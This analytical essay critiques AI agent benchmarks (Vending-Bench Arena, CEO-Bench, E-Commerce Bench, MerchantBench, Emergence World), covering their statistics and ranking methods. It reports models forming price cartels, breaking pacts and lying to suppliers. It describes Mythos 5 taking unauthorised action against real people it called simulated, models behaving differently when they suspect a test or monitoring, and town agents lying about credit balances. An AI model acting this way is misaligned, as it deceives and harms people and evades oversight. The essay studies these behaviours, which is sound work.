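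A rating doesn't record how a model won either. In the third round of Murphy's sample game, one player complained that two others were using nearly identical phrases and must be coordinating. It also believed it had a pact with one of them that neither would vote against the other, and it kept its side. Its supposed partner helped vote it out and went on to win the game. The rating counts this the same as a win without a broken promise. The logs show the difference, and Murphy has published them so that others can study such behaviour.

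### Misconduct and the instruction to win

The goal that Andon Labs sets makes it harder to judge a model's character from the Arena's logs, for example to conclude that Opus 5 is a cheat and GPT-5.5 an honest trader. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the instruction to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". A model that fixes prices under this instruction is at least partly doing what it was told. Similarly, people who lie in a game of Diplomacy, where deceit is part of the play, aren't showing that they are dishonest in general.

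A reasonable reply is that developers want their models to keep to ethical standards even when a user pushes them not to, so a prompt that pushes is a fair test of whether they do.

The two views are compatible if the claim is narrow. The Arena measures how models respond to a strong instruction to win. It is weak evidence of how they would run a shop for an owner who asked for a decent profit. Every model gets the same instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain why Opus 5 joined cartels in six games and Opus 5.5 in none. Differences between models are therefore better evidence than the amount of misconduct by any one of them. Even then, one model may take "whatever it takes" literally while another assumes that the law still applies. A direct test would run the same line-up with two prompts, one stating that ordinary commercial law holds. If Opus 5 stopped joining cartels under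 that prompt, obedience would explain most of what it did.

According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in the single-player version. Part of the difference must come from opportunity, because a model without competitors has nobody to fix prices with. A fairer comparison would count only misconduct that is possible in both versions, such as lying to suppliers or refusing refunds.

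The reasons models write down before acting give some further evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 turning down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also declined, but wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". A count of cartels would treat the two refusals as equal. But if the stated reasons are the real ones, Opus 4.8 might collude where it expected no penalty, while Sonnet 4.5 would not.

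*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company tentatively suggests that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect and gives less weight to how much harm they would do, but it warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Fable 5 may also have refused because insurance fraud is a familiar crime with a clear name, while a hint to a competitor about prices is easier to mistake for ordinary business.

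### Models that suspect a simulation

Andon Labs had a second explanation for Opus 4.6's behaviour besides the prompt. Its researchers thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a game, and they noted that models can misbehave when they believe this (*Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). Fable 5 explicitly wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If this explanation is right, a cartel in the Arena is little evidence of how a model would behave outside a game.

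Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs rejects the comparison. According to TechFeed, he argued after the Opus 5 results that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that models can likewise tell a benchmark from real operations. Those results came out five days after Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supports Petersson's argument. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security test in July 2026 during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people outside the test, whom it had wrongly described as simulated. In later, fully simulated reconstructions, the model often carried on even in situations where it answered, when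 asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Its remarks about simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse for what it was already doing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that its surroundings are simulated.

The incident shows that this error happens outside thought experiments, though a single case can't establish how often. Readers therefore can't dismiss a model's behavior in the Arena just because the model identified the situation as a game.

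Suspicion can also make a model behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Järviniemi and colleagues think that greater awareness may partly explain why Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models in their reconstructions. It may also help explain why Opus 5.5 refused to collude thirty times in the Arena. Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation might contain, which is one way suspicion could restrain a model. Suspecting a simulation seems to have made Fable 5 less restrained and Opus 4.8 more so, so readers can't correct for simulation awareness by assuming that real conduct would always be better, or always worse.

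This kind of awareness is now very common in the newest models. AISI published its latest findings on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

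Searching an event log for remarks about being in a simulation can miss most cases in which a model suspects it is in one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. So if no model mentions a simulation in an Arena log, that is weak evidence that none of them suspected one.

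The suspicion matters for the Arena if it changes what a model does. The blogger cheema (2026) distinguishes the suspicion from its effect in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and criticises Anthropic for leaving the effect largely unmeasured. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and that this shaped a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% partly because Anthropic counted only cases linked to a particular choice, while AISI counted every episode in which the model considered whether it was being tested. Neither figure shows whether the choices became better or worse.

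To support a claim about cartels, researchers would need to compare how often a model colludes when it believes the market is real with how often it does so when it believes the market is simulated. They can't get this by sorting the steps of existing logs, because a model may mention the simulation only after it has decided to collude. They would have to change the belief itself, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described, while keeping the line-up and prompt the same. This would take more games than most Arena line-ups have had. With three games under each condition, even if cartels formed in every game under one condition and in none under the other, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of that result arising by luck. With five games each, the chance would be 1 in 252.

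## CEO-Bench: fixed rules and controlled chance

In both of Andon Labs' simulations, a model's score depends partly on how another language model happens to reply. CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues at Princeton released in June 2026, uses formulas in place of nearly all characters played by language models, and it uses the same random seed for every model tested. Each model runs its own copy of a software company for 500 simulated days.

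### The company and its hidden customers

The company, NovaMind, sells subscriptions to a software product. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds on the last day. If its cash drops below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent manages NovaMind by writing Python programs that can call 34 tools. These tools let it set prices, buy advertising, pay for development and support, negotiate with large customers or post on a simulated social network. A database of 19 tables records orders, subscriptions, support tickets and so on. The agent can take any number of turns before moving on to the next simulated week.

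The simulator models each customer individually. Customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum budget and a minimum quality standard, which rises with the price. A customer subscribes if the product meets that standard, reconsiders the plans on every billing day, and cancels if none is good enough. The agent can't see these preferences and has to infer them from who signs up, who leaves and who complains.

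Competitors make the customers more demanding over time. When a competitor launches something, the basic rise in everyone's standard is

max(random jump, u × H)

where H is the part of the agent's general product improvements that competitors have not yet copied, and u is a random fraction between 0.2 and 0.5. If the random jump is 2 points and u is 0.4, a company with H = 3 faces a rise of 2 points, while a company with H = 10 faces a rise of 4. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into these. Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, put in 11%.

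### One advertising campaign in the cash equation

With some of the terms grouped together, the company's cash changes each day like this:

cash tomorrow = cash today + subscription payments + in-app advertising income − computing and capacity − support − development − advertising − research

As an invented example, suppose the agent spends $1,000 a day for a week on advertising to one group. The campaign attracts 20 prospects a day, and half of them subscribe at $25 a month, which makes 70 customers. Cash falls by $7,000 that week, but the customers pay only every 30 days. If each customer uses $5 of computing a month, the 70 customers bring in $1,400 per billing period after computing costs. The campaign recovers its cost after five payments, or about 150 days.

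Now suppose a competitor launches a better product after the third payment and 28 of the 70 customers leave. The campaign has recovered $4,200 by then. The remaining 42 customers bring in $840 per period, so the campaign needs four more payments to break even instead of two. The agent could have spent more on development to keep the customers who left, but that money leaves the account at once, and each extra dollar buys less than the one before. Doubling the spending on one group from $5,000 to $10,000 a day raises the daily gain in quality by only 58%. The departures also damage the company's reputation, so the next $1,000 of advertising attracts fewer prospects. By the time this affects the cash balance, the agent may have changed several other things, making it hard to tell which was responsible.

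The same campaign would lose money if it began on day 400, because only three payments would arrive before the end. To score well, an agent should therefore stop investing at some point and collect what it can. In GPT-5.6 Sol's best run, the company had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's company lost all of its customers around the middle of the simulation. A real owner would object to this, but CEO-Bench counts only cash, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model could run a lasting business than the benchmark's name suggests.

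### Formulas in place of characters

Large customers in CEO-Bench negotiate by formula. Each has a highest price it would accept at the product's current quality, and its offers move towards that price each turn. For example, a customer with a highest price of $100 a seat might offer $60, then $80, then $90, halving the gap each time. The agent can wait for a better offer, although the customer eventually stops replying, or it can raise the highest price by improving the product. It can't raise that price with a more persuasive message or by inventing a rival's discount, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vending-Bench. The main exception to the use of formulas seems to be the agent's own social media posts, which receive a "judged" reaction score from each customer group.

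Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured how far a model-played environment can drift from the real one. They used two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). An agent attempted each task in the real game and again in a version where a language model made up the game's responses from a description and the history so far. The researchers then replayed the actions from the model-played version in the real game.

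| Game | Success in the real game | Success in the model-played game | Same actions replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |

In one ALFWorld episode, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put", which does nothing in the real game because the game doesn't support it. The model-played version reported that the box was in place and stayed consistent with that report, so the agent "succeeded". Many ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object, so this one mistake may account for much of the drop to 3%. Negotiations don't depend on exact commands, so Vending-Bench needn't have a gap this large. But the ALFWorld result still shows that an agent can have a high success rate in a model-played environment with actions that fail outside it.

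Model-played environments improved when Long and colleagues gave the model an organised record of earlier games and software that kept track of the state, with replayed success rising to 85% in ALFWorld and 60% in SciWorld. Their experiment doesn't show whether errors by the environment model would change a ranking of the models being tested. Those errors could change it if some of the tested models try impossible actions more often than others, or are better at persuading a simulated character to accept them.

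A simulation can also keep the conversation and fix only the decisions. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. A program decides every supplier's price, concession and acceptance, and a language model only puts the decision into words. If the model misstates a price, the software refuses the deal. Fan and colleagues chose this design to avoid a "jailbreaking contest", in which the most eloquent agent talks suppliers into selling below their minimum price. The wording still varies from run to run, but it matters mostly for spotting fraud, because 152 of the 576 suppliers are dishonest and some of them can be detected only by what they write.

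Chance still affected outcomes even though all the runs shared one seed, because a model's own choices involve randomness. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their five runs and survived the others. These results contradict Fan and colleagues' conclusion that any difference in outcome comes entirely from the agent's policy and not from chance.

Fixed rules also have a drawback, since the builder's assumptions always hold in the simulation. In some of E-Commerce Bench's product categories, sales fall when the price moves away from a reference price in either direction, so a discount drives customers away. An agent that knows how shops usually work will do worse in those categories until it notices the difference. CEO-Bench represents the whole product as one quality score, so an agent can't win by having a better product idea.

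### Keeping chance events in step

A seed determines a list of random numbers, which the simulator uses in order. Suppose the list begins 0.31, 0.87, and a competitor launches a product whenever its number is below 0.5. Model A starts a research project, which uses the 0.31, so the competitor gets 0.87 and doesn't launch. Model B starts no project, so the competitor gets 0.31 and launches. B now faces a competing product that A doesn't, only because A started a research project.

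Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving each part of the simulator its own random-number generator. The competitor gets the same number in both runs, whatever the research department is doing. Market research also uncovers new customer groups in the same order whenever the seed is the same.

Statisticians call this technique common random numbers, and it can make comparisons much more precise. If X and Y are the final balances of two models, the variance of the difference between them is

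Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the two models tend to do well in the same worlds. Suppose each model's balance has a standard deviation of $3 million across worlds, so each variance is 9. If the models run in unrelated worlds, the covariance is zero, the variance of the difference is 18, and its standard deviation is $4.2 million. If they run in the same worlds and their results have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 3 × 3 = 7.2. The variance of the difference falls to 18 − 2 × 7.2 = 3.6, and its standard deviation to $1.9 million. Getting the same precision with unrelated worlds would take five times as many runs.

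Long simulations lose much of this benefit because the two companies become less alike, and the same random number can then affect them differently. A draw of 0.03 causes an outage at a company with a 5% outage risk but not at one with a 2% risk. The same competitor launch does more harm to a company that has made large general improvements, as in the example with H = 10. If part of the simulator draws one random number per customer, a company with 10,000 customers and a company with 50 soon reach different places in the same list of numbers. After a year, the two companies may share little except events that no agent can influence, such as the business cycle. If the correlation falls to 0.2, the variance of the difference is 14.4, only a fifth less than with unrelated worlds.

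To get this saving, researchers have to run both models on several seeds and compare them seed by seed. Chen and colleagues' runs all used seed 42, so each model's runs differ only because of its own randomness, which the other model doesn't share. The three runs therefore show how the models compare only in the world that seed 42 generates. If that world has an early recession, cautious models will benefit in every run, and more runs with the same seed won't reveal that their advantage depends on the seed.

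*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates one year of running a start-up. It tests each of its 12 models on three seeds and reports the averages. From a starting balance of $200,000, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost an eleventh as much to run. Three seeds are a small sample, but averaging over them makes a model less likely to come first just because one simulated world suits it.

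### Results in June and July

The table gives the results from the July 2026 version of CEO-Bench.

| Model | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Cash in best run | Mean days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $70,620 | 414 |
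| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | $64,459 | 471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | $59,625 | 286 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | $54,327 | 377 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $43,598 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $38,166 | 419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 | 401 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | $0 | 156 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | $0 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | $0 | 136 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 | 36 |

Only three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. To look for skills that might explain the differences, Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three weaker models. The two stronger models put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each customer group, which the agent has to discover from its own sales data. They also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. These two measures explain more about why a run went well than the final balance does. A third measure,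 how often a model wrote the word "if" in its notes, is a much weaker sign of planning, since a model can use the word often without planning well.

In the June results, Fable 5's best run made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8's $27.8 million and GPT-5.5's $21.3 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. In the July results, GPT-5.5's best run made only $33,260. Luck may explain part of the fall, since each figure is the best of only three runs. The rules may also have changed. The July paper's main text describes a tight usage limit as a deduction from the quality a customer perceives, while its appendix describes it as a multiplier that can shrink all of that quality towards zero. Whatever the cause, a CEO-Bench score means little unless the benchmark version is reported with it.

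The change also reversed a headline finding. Three models beat Chen and colleagues' baseline in the June version, but none did in July. The baseline, a simple set of rules that uses no language model, made $15.76 million in both versions.

### What the rule-based baseline shows

The baseline charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans. It concentrates on one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improvements for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts capacity to recent usage and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research or negotiation.

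The baseline had two advantages over the language models, so its result doesn't show that the best models are worse managers than a few lines of code. First, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules (two price lists, two choices of customers, three spending levels and two cash limits) for the full 500 days on seed 42, the same seed used to score the baseline, and reported the best. Second, the baseline looks up the best advertising channel in a simulator table that the models can't see.

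The baseline proves that a simple, steady policy could have made $15.76 million in this world, and that no model found one as good in the July runs. A fairer test of the rules would be to pick the best of the 24 versions on some seeds and score it on others.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could make at most about $2.2 billion. This is a much looser guide than the baseline, because it is based on a plan that spends nearly $2.2 billion over the 500 days and assumes that a company with $1 million in the bank never runs short of cash.

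### How best-run rankings favour erratic models

From each model's three runs, Chen and colleagues select the surviving run with the most cash or, if every run went bankrupt, the one that lasted longest. They publish all three, but the main table and much of the analysis use the selected run.

If results follow a bell curve, the expected best of three runs is

mean + 0.85 standard deviations

A steady model with a mean of $5 million and a standard deviation of $0.5 million would have an expected best run of about $5.4 million. An erratic model with a mean of $4 million and a standard deviation of $4 million would have an expected best run of $7.4 million. The erratic model would probably rank first, although it makes $1 million less on average.

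GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case, with one very profitable run and two bankruptcies. Its average is $3.8 million if the bankruptcies count as zero, but its median run is a bankruptcy. A strategy that works only one time in three will succeed at least once in 70% of three-run tests, so a table of best runs will usually show it as a success.

Sol would still rank second if the table used averages. Fable 5 went bankrupt once, so its average is at least $4.2 million, and Opus 4.8's is at most $1.6 million. The order would change lower down. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks above Kimi K2.6 because its best run made $59,625 to Kimi's $43,598, but Haiku went bankrupt twice and Kimi never did, so Kimi would be the better choice for someone who wanted to avoid bankruptcy.

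E-Commerce Bench (Fan et al.) handles this better. It ranks models by the mean of five runs, including bankrupt ones, and plots each run separately.

### Weaker competitors and a 50-day run

Chen and colleagues also changed the simulation to see what makes it difficult. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the manager, they reduced how much of the agent's progress competitors could copy, then made competitors ignore that progress, and finally removed the competitors. Weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing them made it much easier. This supports the claim that a changing market is a large part of the challenge. Because they tested only one model, the results can't show whether the ranking of models would also change. It might, because general improvements are worth more when nobody copies them, which would help models that neglect targeted improvements.

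In another test, the company ran for only 50 days, and the agents knew this. No model finished above $1 million. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle even with short-term goals. But the simulator is designed so that costs come first. Fable 5's best full-length run was down to about $626,000 on day 30 and finished with $12.6 million, and an advertising campaign like the one above could not pay for itself in 50 days. A loss after 50 days counts against a model only if a profit was possible. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 made a profit over 50 days in the June version, which is some evidence that it was possible, at least in that version.

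### Harnesses and human players

Chen and colleagues built a simple harness because two open-source ones did not manage the context reliably over 500 days. Fable 5 and Sol did worse in their makers' coding harnesses than in the simple one, and the June version reported the same for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coding harnesses' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, led the models to act less often.

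A more elaborate harness can also help. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online shop for a year, three times in each of two harnesses. The shop can list 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843 real ones. One harness, ReAct, offers little beyond the shop's own tools, while the other, Hermes, adds tools for running code, planning and memory. Final net assets were 53% higher on average with Hermes, and seven of the eight models did better. Qwen3.7-Max rose from sixth place with ReAct to first with Hermes, though its results varied too much for three runs to establish that it was the best. Each ranking is a guide to choosing a model for use with that harness.

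GPT-5.6 Sol performed consistently in MerchantBench. With ReAct, the standard deviation of its three results was 3.3% of their mean, whereas in CEO-Bench it either made a lot of money or failed. One likely reason is that the shop in MerchantBench buys an item only after a customer has ordered it, so a bad choice of product costs little. How erratic a model looks therefore depends on how much its mistakes cost in the simulation.

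MerchantBench also includes human players, which the CEO-Bench table lacks. Three people with no online selling experience each ran the shop for one simulated year over five real days. They finished with an average of RMB 217,610, from a starting total of RMB 3,000. The best combination of model and harness averaged RMB 59,460, 27% of the human average. A rule-based baseline made RMB 24,480 and beat six of the 16 combinations. It chose products from a daily market report that the models could also read, so it lacked the inside information that helped the CEO-Bench baseline.

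The human players had a lower profit margin than Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, 35% against 47%, but handled nearly five times as many orders. They also kept working all year and changed their products with the seasons, while many of the models did less as the year went on. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods in which it could act. In another, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded on day 282 that the simulation would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty places in the shop although 83 days were left.

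Three people are a small sample, and they used a visual dashboard while the models used text tools, so the interface may explain some of the gap. Still, Shi and colleagues report that these beginners made RMB 217,610 on average under the simulation's own rules, which is firmer evidence of room for improvement than a calculated maximum that nobody has reached.

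## Emergence World: five towns that differ only in the model

Simulated towns are older than most of the simulated businesses. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google built Smallville, where 25 agents running on ChatGPT planned their days and socialised. A year later, the start-up Altera put more than a thousand agents into the game Minecraft for Project Sid. DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026) recounts that they divided up the work, opened markets and developed the beginnings of a religion. Smallville covered at most seven simulated days and Project Sid four hours of real time, and neither compared models from different companies. That comparison is the main purpose of Emergence World, which the New York company Emergence AI released in May 2026.

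### How a town works

Each town has ten agents and more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents' names and jobs are the same in every town. An agent can act only by calling one of more than 120 tools, for actions such as walking, talking, writing a blog post and punching somebody. Many tools work in only one place. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. The software enforces this regardless of what the agent says. Each agent has three kinds of memory: a timestamped record of events, a diary in which it sums up its experiences, and notes on its relationship with every other agent.

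An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero or if the town votes to remove the agent. Agents recharge at home by spending ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more in a regular contest, where agents present their recent achievements and the others vote on who deserves the grant. Agents can also ask for credits as a gift or steal them.

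Any agent can propose a law. The proposer automatically votes yes, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes to reach the 70% threshold. Agents can vote to change the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent. Invisible agents, also language models, carry out the decisions, write a daily newspaper and review blog posts and code. A database stores every action, message and vote.

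The town as a whole has no goal. The prompt tells each agent to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", but parts of it invite conflict. Agents have a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating people among the ways to satisfy it, then adds that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job is to create conflict, if necessary through "physical confrontations". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to give the agents real moral dilemmas. The crime count therefore measures how a model responds when its instructions both suggest violence and forbid it. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do without that suggestion.

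### Fifteen days in five towns

Four towns ran on one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town was mixed, with three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five began with the same rules, tools and resources. Temperature (how random the text is) and context size stayed at each company's defaults, so they may have varied along with the model.

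| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | most votes, close to 55% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | no votes | 0 |

A crime here is a punch, theft or arson that succeeded. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any, but they didn't do what they needed to stay alive.

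The study's eleven indicators also cover how much of the town the agents explored, what they published, their relationships, their economy, and any laws and tools they added. The ranking of the towns depends on the indicator. The agents in Claude's town added 32 articles to their constitution, more than in any other town, while those in the mixed town visited every building and published the most. Akkil and colleagues therefore argue against ranking the towns on any single number.

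Some indicators also aren't comparable between towns, because they depend on who is still alive. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.59 in the mixed town, which had three survivors, and 0.48 in Claude's, which had ten. Its maximum possible value is 0.67 among three survivors and 0.90 among ten.

### Crimes per agent-day

With 683 crimes against 183, Gemini's town looks almost four times as lawless as Grok's. But Gemini's agents had fifteen days to commit crimes, and Grok's had about four. Dividing by the number of agents and days gives

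Grok: 183 / (10 × 4) = 4.6 crimes per agent-day

Gemini: 683 / (10 × 15) = 4.6 crimes per agent-day

The Grok figure is approximate. Grok's agents were active on six calendar dates, so the run may have lasted longer than four days, and over five days the rate would be 3.7. But agents that died early had less time to commit crimes, and if the average agent lived for three days, the rate would be 6.1. Akkil and colleagues also give the share of all actions that were violations, which is similar too, at 4.6% for Grok and 5.3% for Gemini.

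If the two towns were about equally violent, violence alone can't explain why only Grok's died out. A punch can't kill anyone in Emergence World. Of the two single-model towns with a lot of crime, one kept all ten agents and the other lost them all. The two with little or no crime split the same way. Theft may have contributed to the deaths in Grok's town by taking credits that the victims needed to recharge, but confirming this would require tracing each death back through the event log.

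Exposure also matters in the mixed town, where the crime count rose steeply until April 8 and then levelled off. In their paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had learned restraint. In an earlier blog post, they mention a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents died.

### Checking the judge against the ledger

Crimes are easy to count because each kind has its own tool, but finding lies requires reading what the agents wrote. Akkil and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag possible deceptions. They then checked every flag against the records of credits, votes and actions.

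| Town | Flags | Verified | False alarms | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the verified cases, an agent begs for credits by telling several others that it has none left and will shut down unless they send it one, while the ledger shows that it still has some. In the "declared experiments" in Claude's town, agents tried to spread claims they knew were false to see how the others would react. The town had passed a law requiring research claims to be testable, and the agents presented the experiments as tests. Akkil and colleagues left them out of the count, but note that this is a matter of definition.

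The false alarms show why a model's judgement needs checking. The judge flagged some agents' truthful reports of a theft or a fire as fabricated. It also treated offers to pay for votes as lies, although an honest offer isn't deceptive, even if vote-buying is objectionable.

The audit confirmed 12 of the judge's 28 deception flags in the mixed town, found seven to be wrong, and had no record to check the other nine against. So between 12 and 21 of the flags were real deceptions. For Claude's town the number is 18 without the experiments and 29 with them. Claude's town has the most verified deceptions, but it may not have had more actual ones than the mixed town.

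Claude's town had 18 deceptions over 150 agent-days and Grok's had four over about 40, so their rates were nearly the same, at 0.12 and 0.10 per agent-day. The counts are also inflated, because a false claim sent to five agents counts as five deceptions. All 29 flags in Claude's town came from about six episodes.

A ledger can prove that a statement was false, but not that the speaker knew it. This matters little for the begging messages, because the prompt shows agents their own balance. But in the mixed town, a transfer by an agent called Genome failed, and two seconds later Genome said it had sent the credit. It may have lied, or it may not have noticed the failure. Akkil and colleagues also count a claim made there about Lux, an agent that didn't exist, as misinformation. The town had passed a proposal to create Lux, and the town hall had marked it as implemented, so whoever made the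 claim may have believed the official record.

The audit also covered only the actions that the judge had flagged. If one in a thousand of the roughly 70,400 unflagged actions involved deception, the judge missed about 70 cases, nearly twice the 39 that the audit verified. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are lower bounds. Checking a random sample of the unflagged actions would give a rough estimate of how many cases the judge missed.

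The judge flagged no deceptions in Claude's town until April 7, the tenth day. A one-week run would have shown no crimes and no lies there. This is one of the study's better arguments for long runs, though it comes from a single town.

### "Healthy" voting

Akkil and colleagues call a town's voting healthy if between 55% and 85% of votes are in favour. They interpret a lower share as gridlock and a higher share as rubber-stamping. They give no evidence that these limits distinguish good discussion from bad, and the voting rules make it doubtful that they do.

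In a town of ten, a proposal passes when six agents besides the proposer vote for it, and fails when four vote against it. Suppose half of a town's proposals pass 6–0 and the other half fail 0–4. Then 60% of all votes are in favour, which counts as healthy, although the voters never disagreed with each other about a proposal. A town whose agents argued over every draft, amended it and then passed it unanimously would score 100% and count as a rubber stamp.

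The 98% in Claude's town could also leave out some disagreement, because a proposal passes automatically with its sixth vote and up to three opponents may never vote. Still, the agents' prompt includes an instruction not to vote for everything, and by this measure Claude's agents voted for almost every proposal.

The 98% is a share of votes, but several news reports misread it. Gizmodo wrote that the town passed 98% of its 58 proposals, or about 57. Passing 57 proposals at six votes each would take 342 votes in favour, more than the town cast in total. At most 54 proposals can have passed.

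It is also unclear which towns fall within the healthy band. The blog post places the mixed and Grok towns inside it and praises the mixed town's debates, but the paper describes the mixed town as close to gridlock and Grok's approval rate as high.

### Ten agents, one town

The ten agents in a town share one history, so the study's fifty agents are not fifty independent tests. In Grok's town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately hit back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations.

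Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. For n agents in a group, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two agents in the same group. If ρ is 0, ten agents count as ten observations. If it is 0.5, they count as 10/5.5 = 1.8, and if it is 1, as one. The published study can't show what ρ is. That would require several towns running on the same model, to see how much they differ, and the figures come from one town per model.

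Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times". They report that the numbers varied between runs but each town's overall behaviour was consistent, and they publish one run of each configuration, which they describe as representative. If Grok's town died out every time and Claude's always survived, that would be better evidence of a difference between the models than any of the indicators. But Akkil and colleagues don't state how many runs they did, how each one ended or how they chose the representative ones.

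Whether outcomes are "consistent" also depends on how the researchers classify each town. They assigned the labels themselves and didn't always follow the written definitions. A town counts as collapsed if more than half of its agents stop operating before the fifteen days are up. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet this definition, but the researchers labeled the first "dysfunction", which requires an intact population, and the second "complexity". They also claim that the outcomes cluster around a small number of types, but they gave the five towns five different labels.

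Emergence World also claims that the outcomes are predictable within the first week. This is trivial for two of the towns, since everyone in them was dead by then. Of the other three, Gemini's had about twice as many suspected violations as the mixed town by April 4, the seventh day. Yet Gemini's agents all survived, so the higher count did not predict an earlier collapse.

The choice of models limits the comparison too. To save money, Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models than each company's best. They consider the four comparable in price, but Anthropic also sells a smaller model, Haiku, which might have matched GPT-5-mini more closely than Sonnet did. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026.

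### Did Claude's agents change in mixed company?

Akkil and colleagues argue for testing whole populations of agents partly because of what they call *normative drift*, the idea that agents pick up the norms of their neighbours. Their main example is Claude, whose agents committed no crimes in their own town. But in the mixed town, the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed three violations in 8,168 actions (0.04%).

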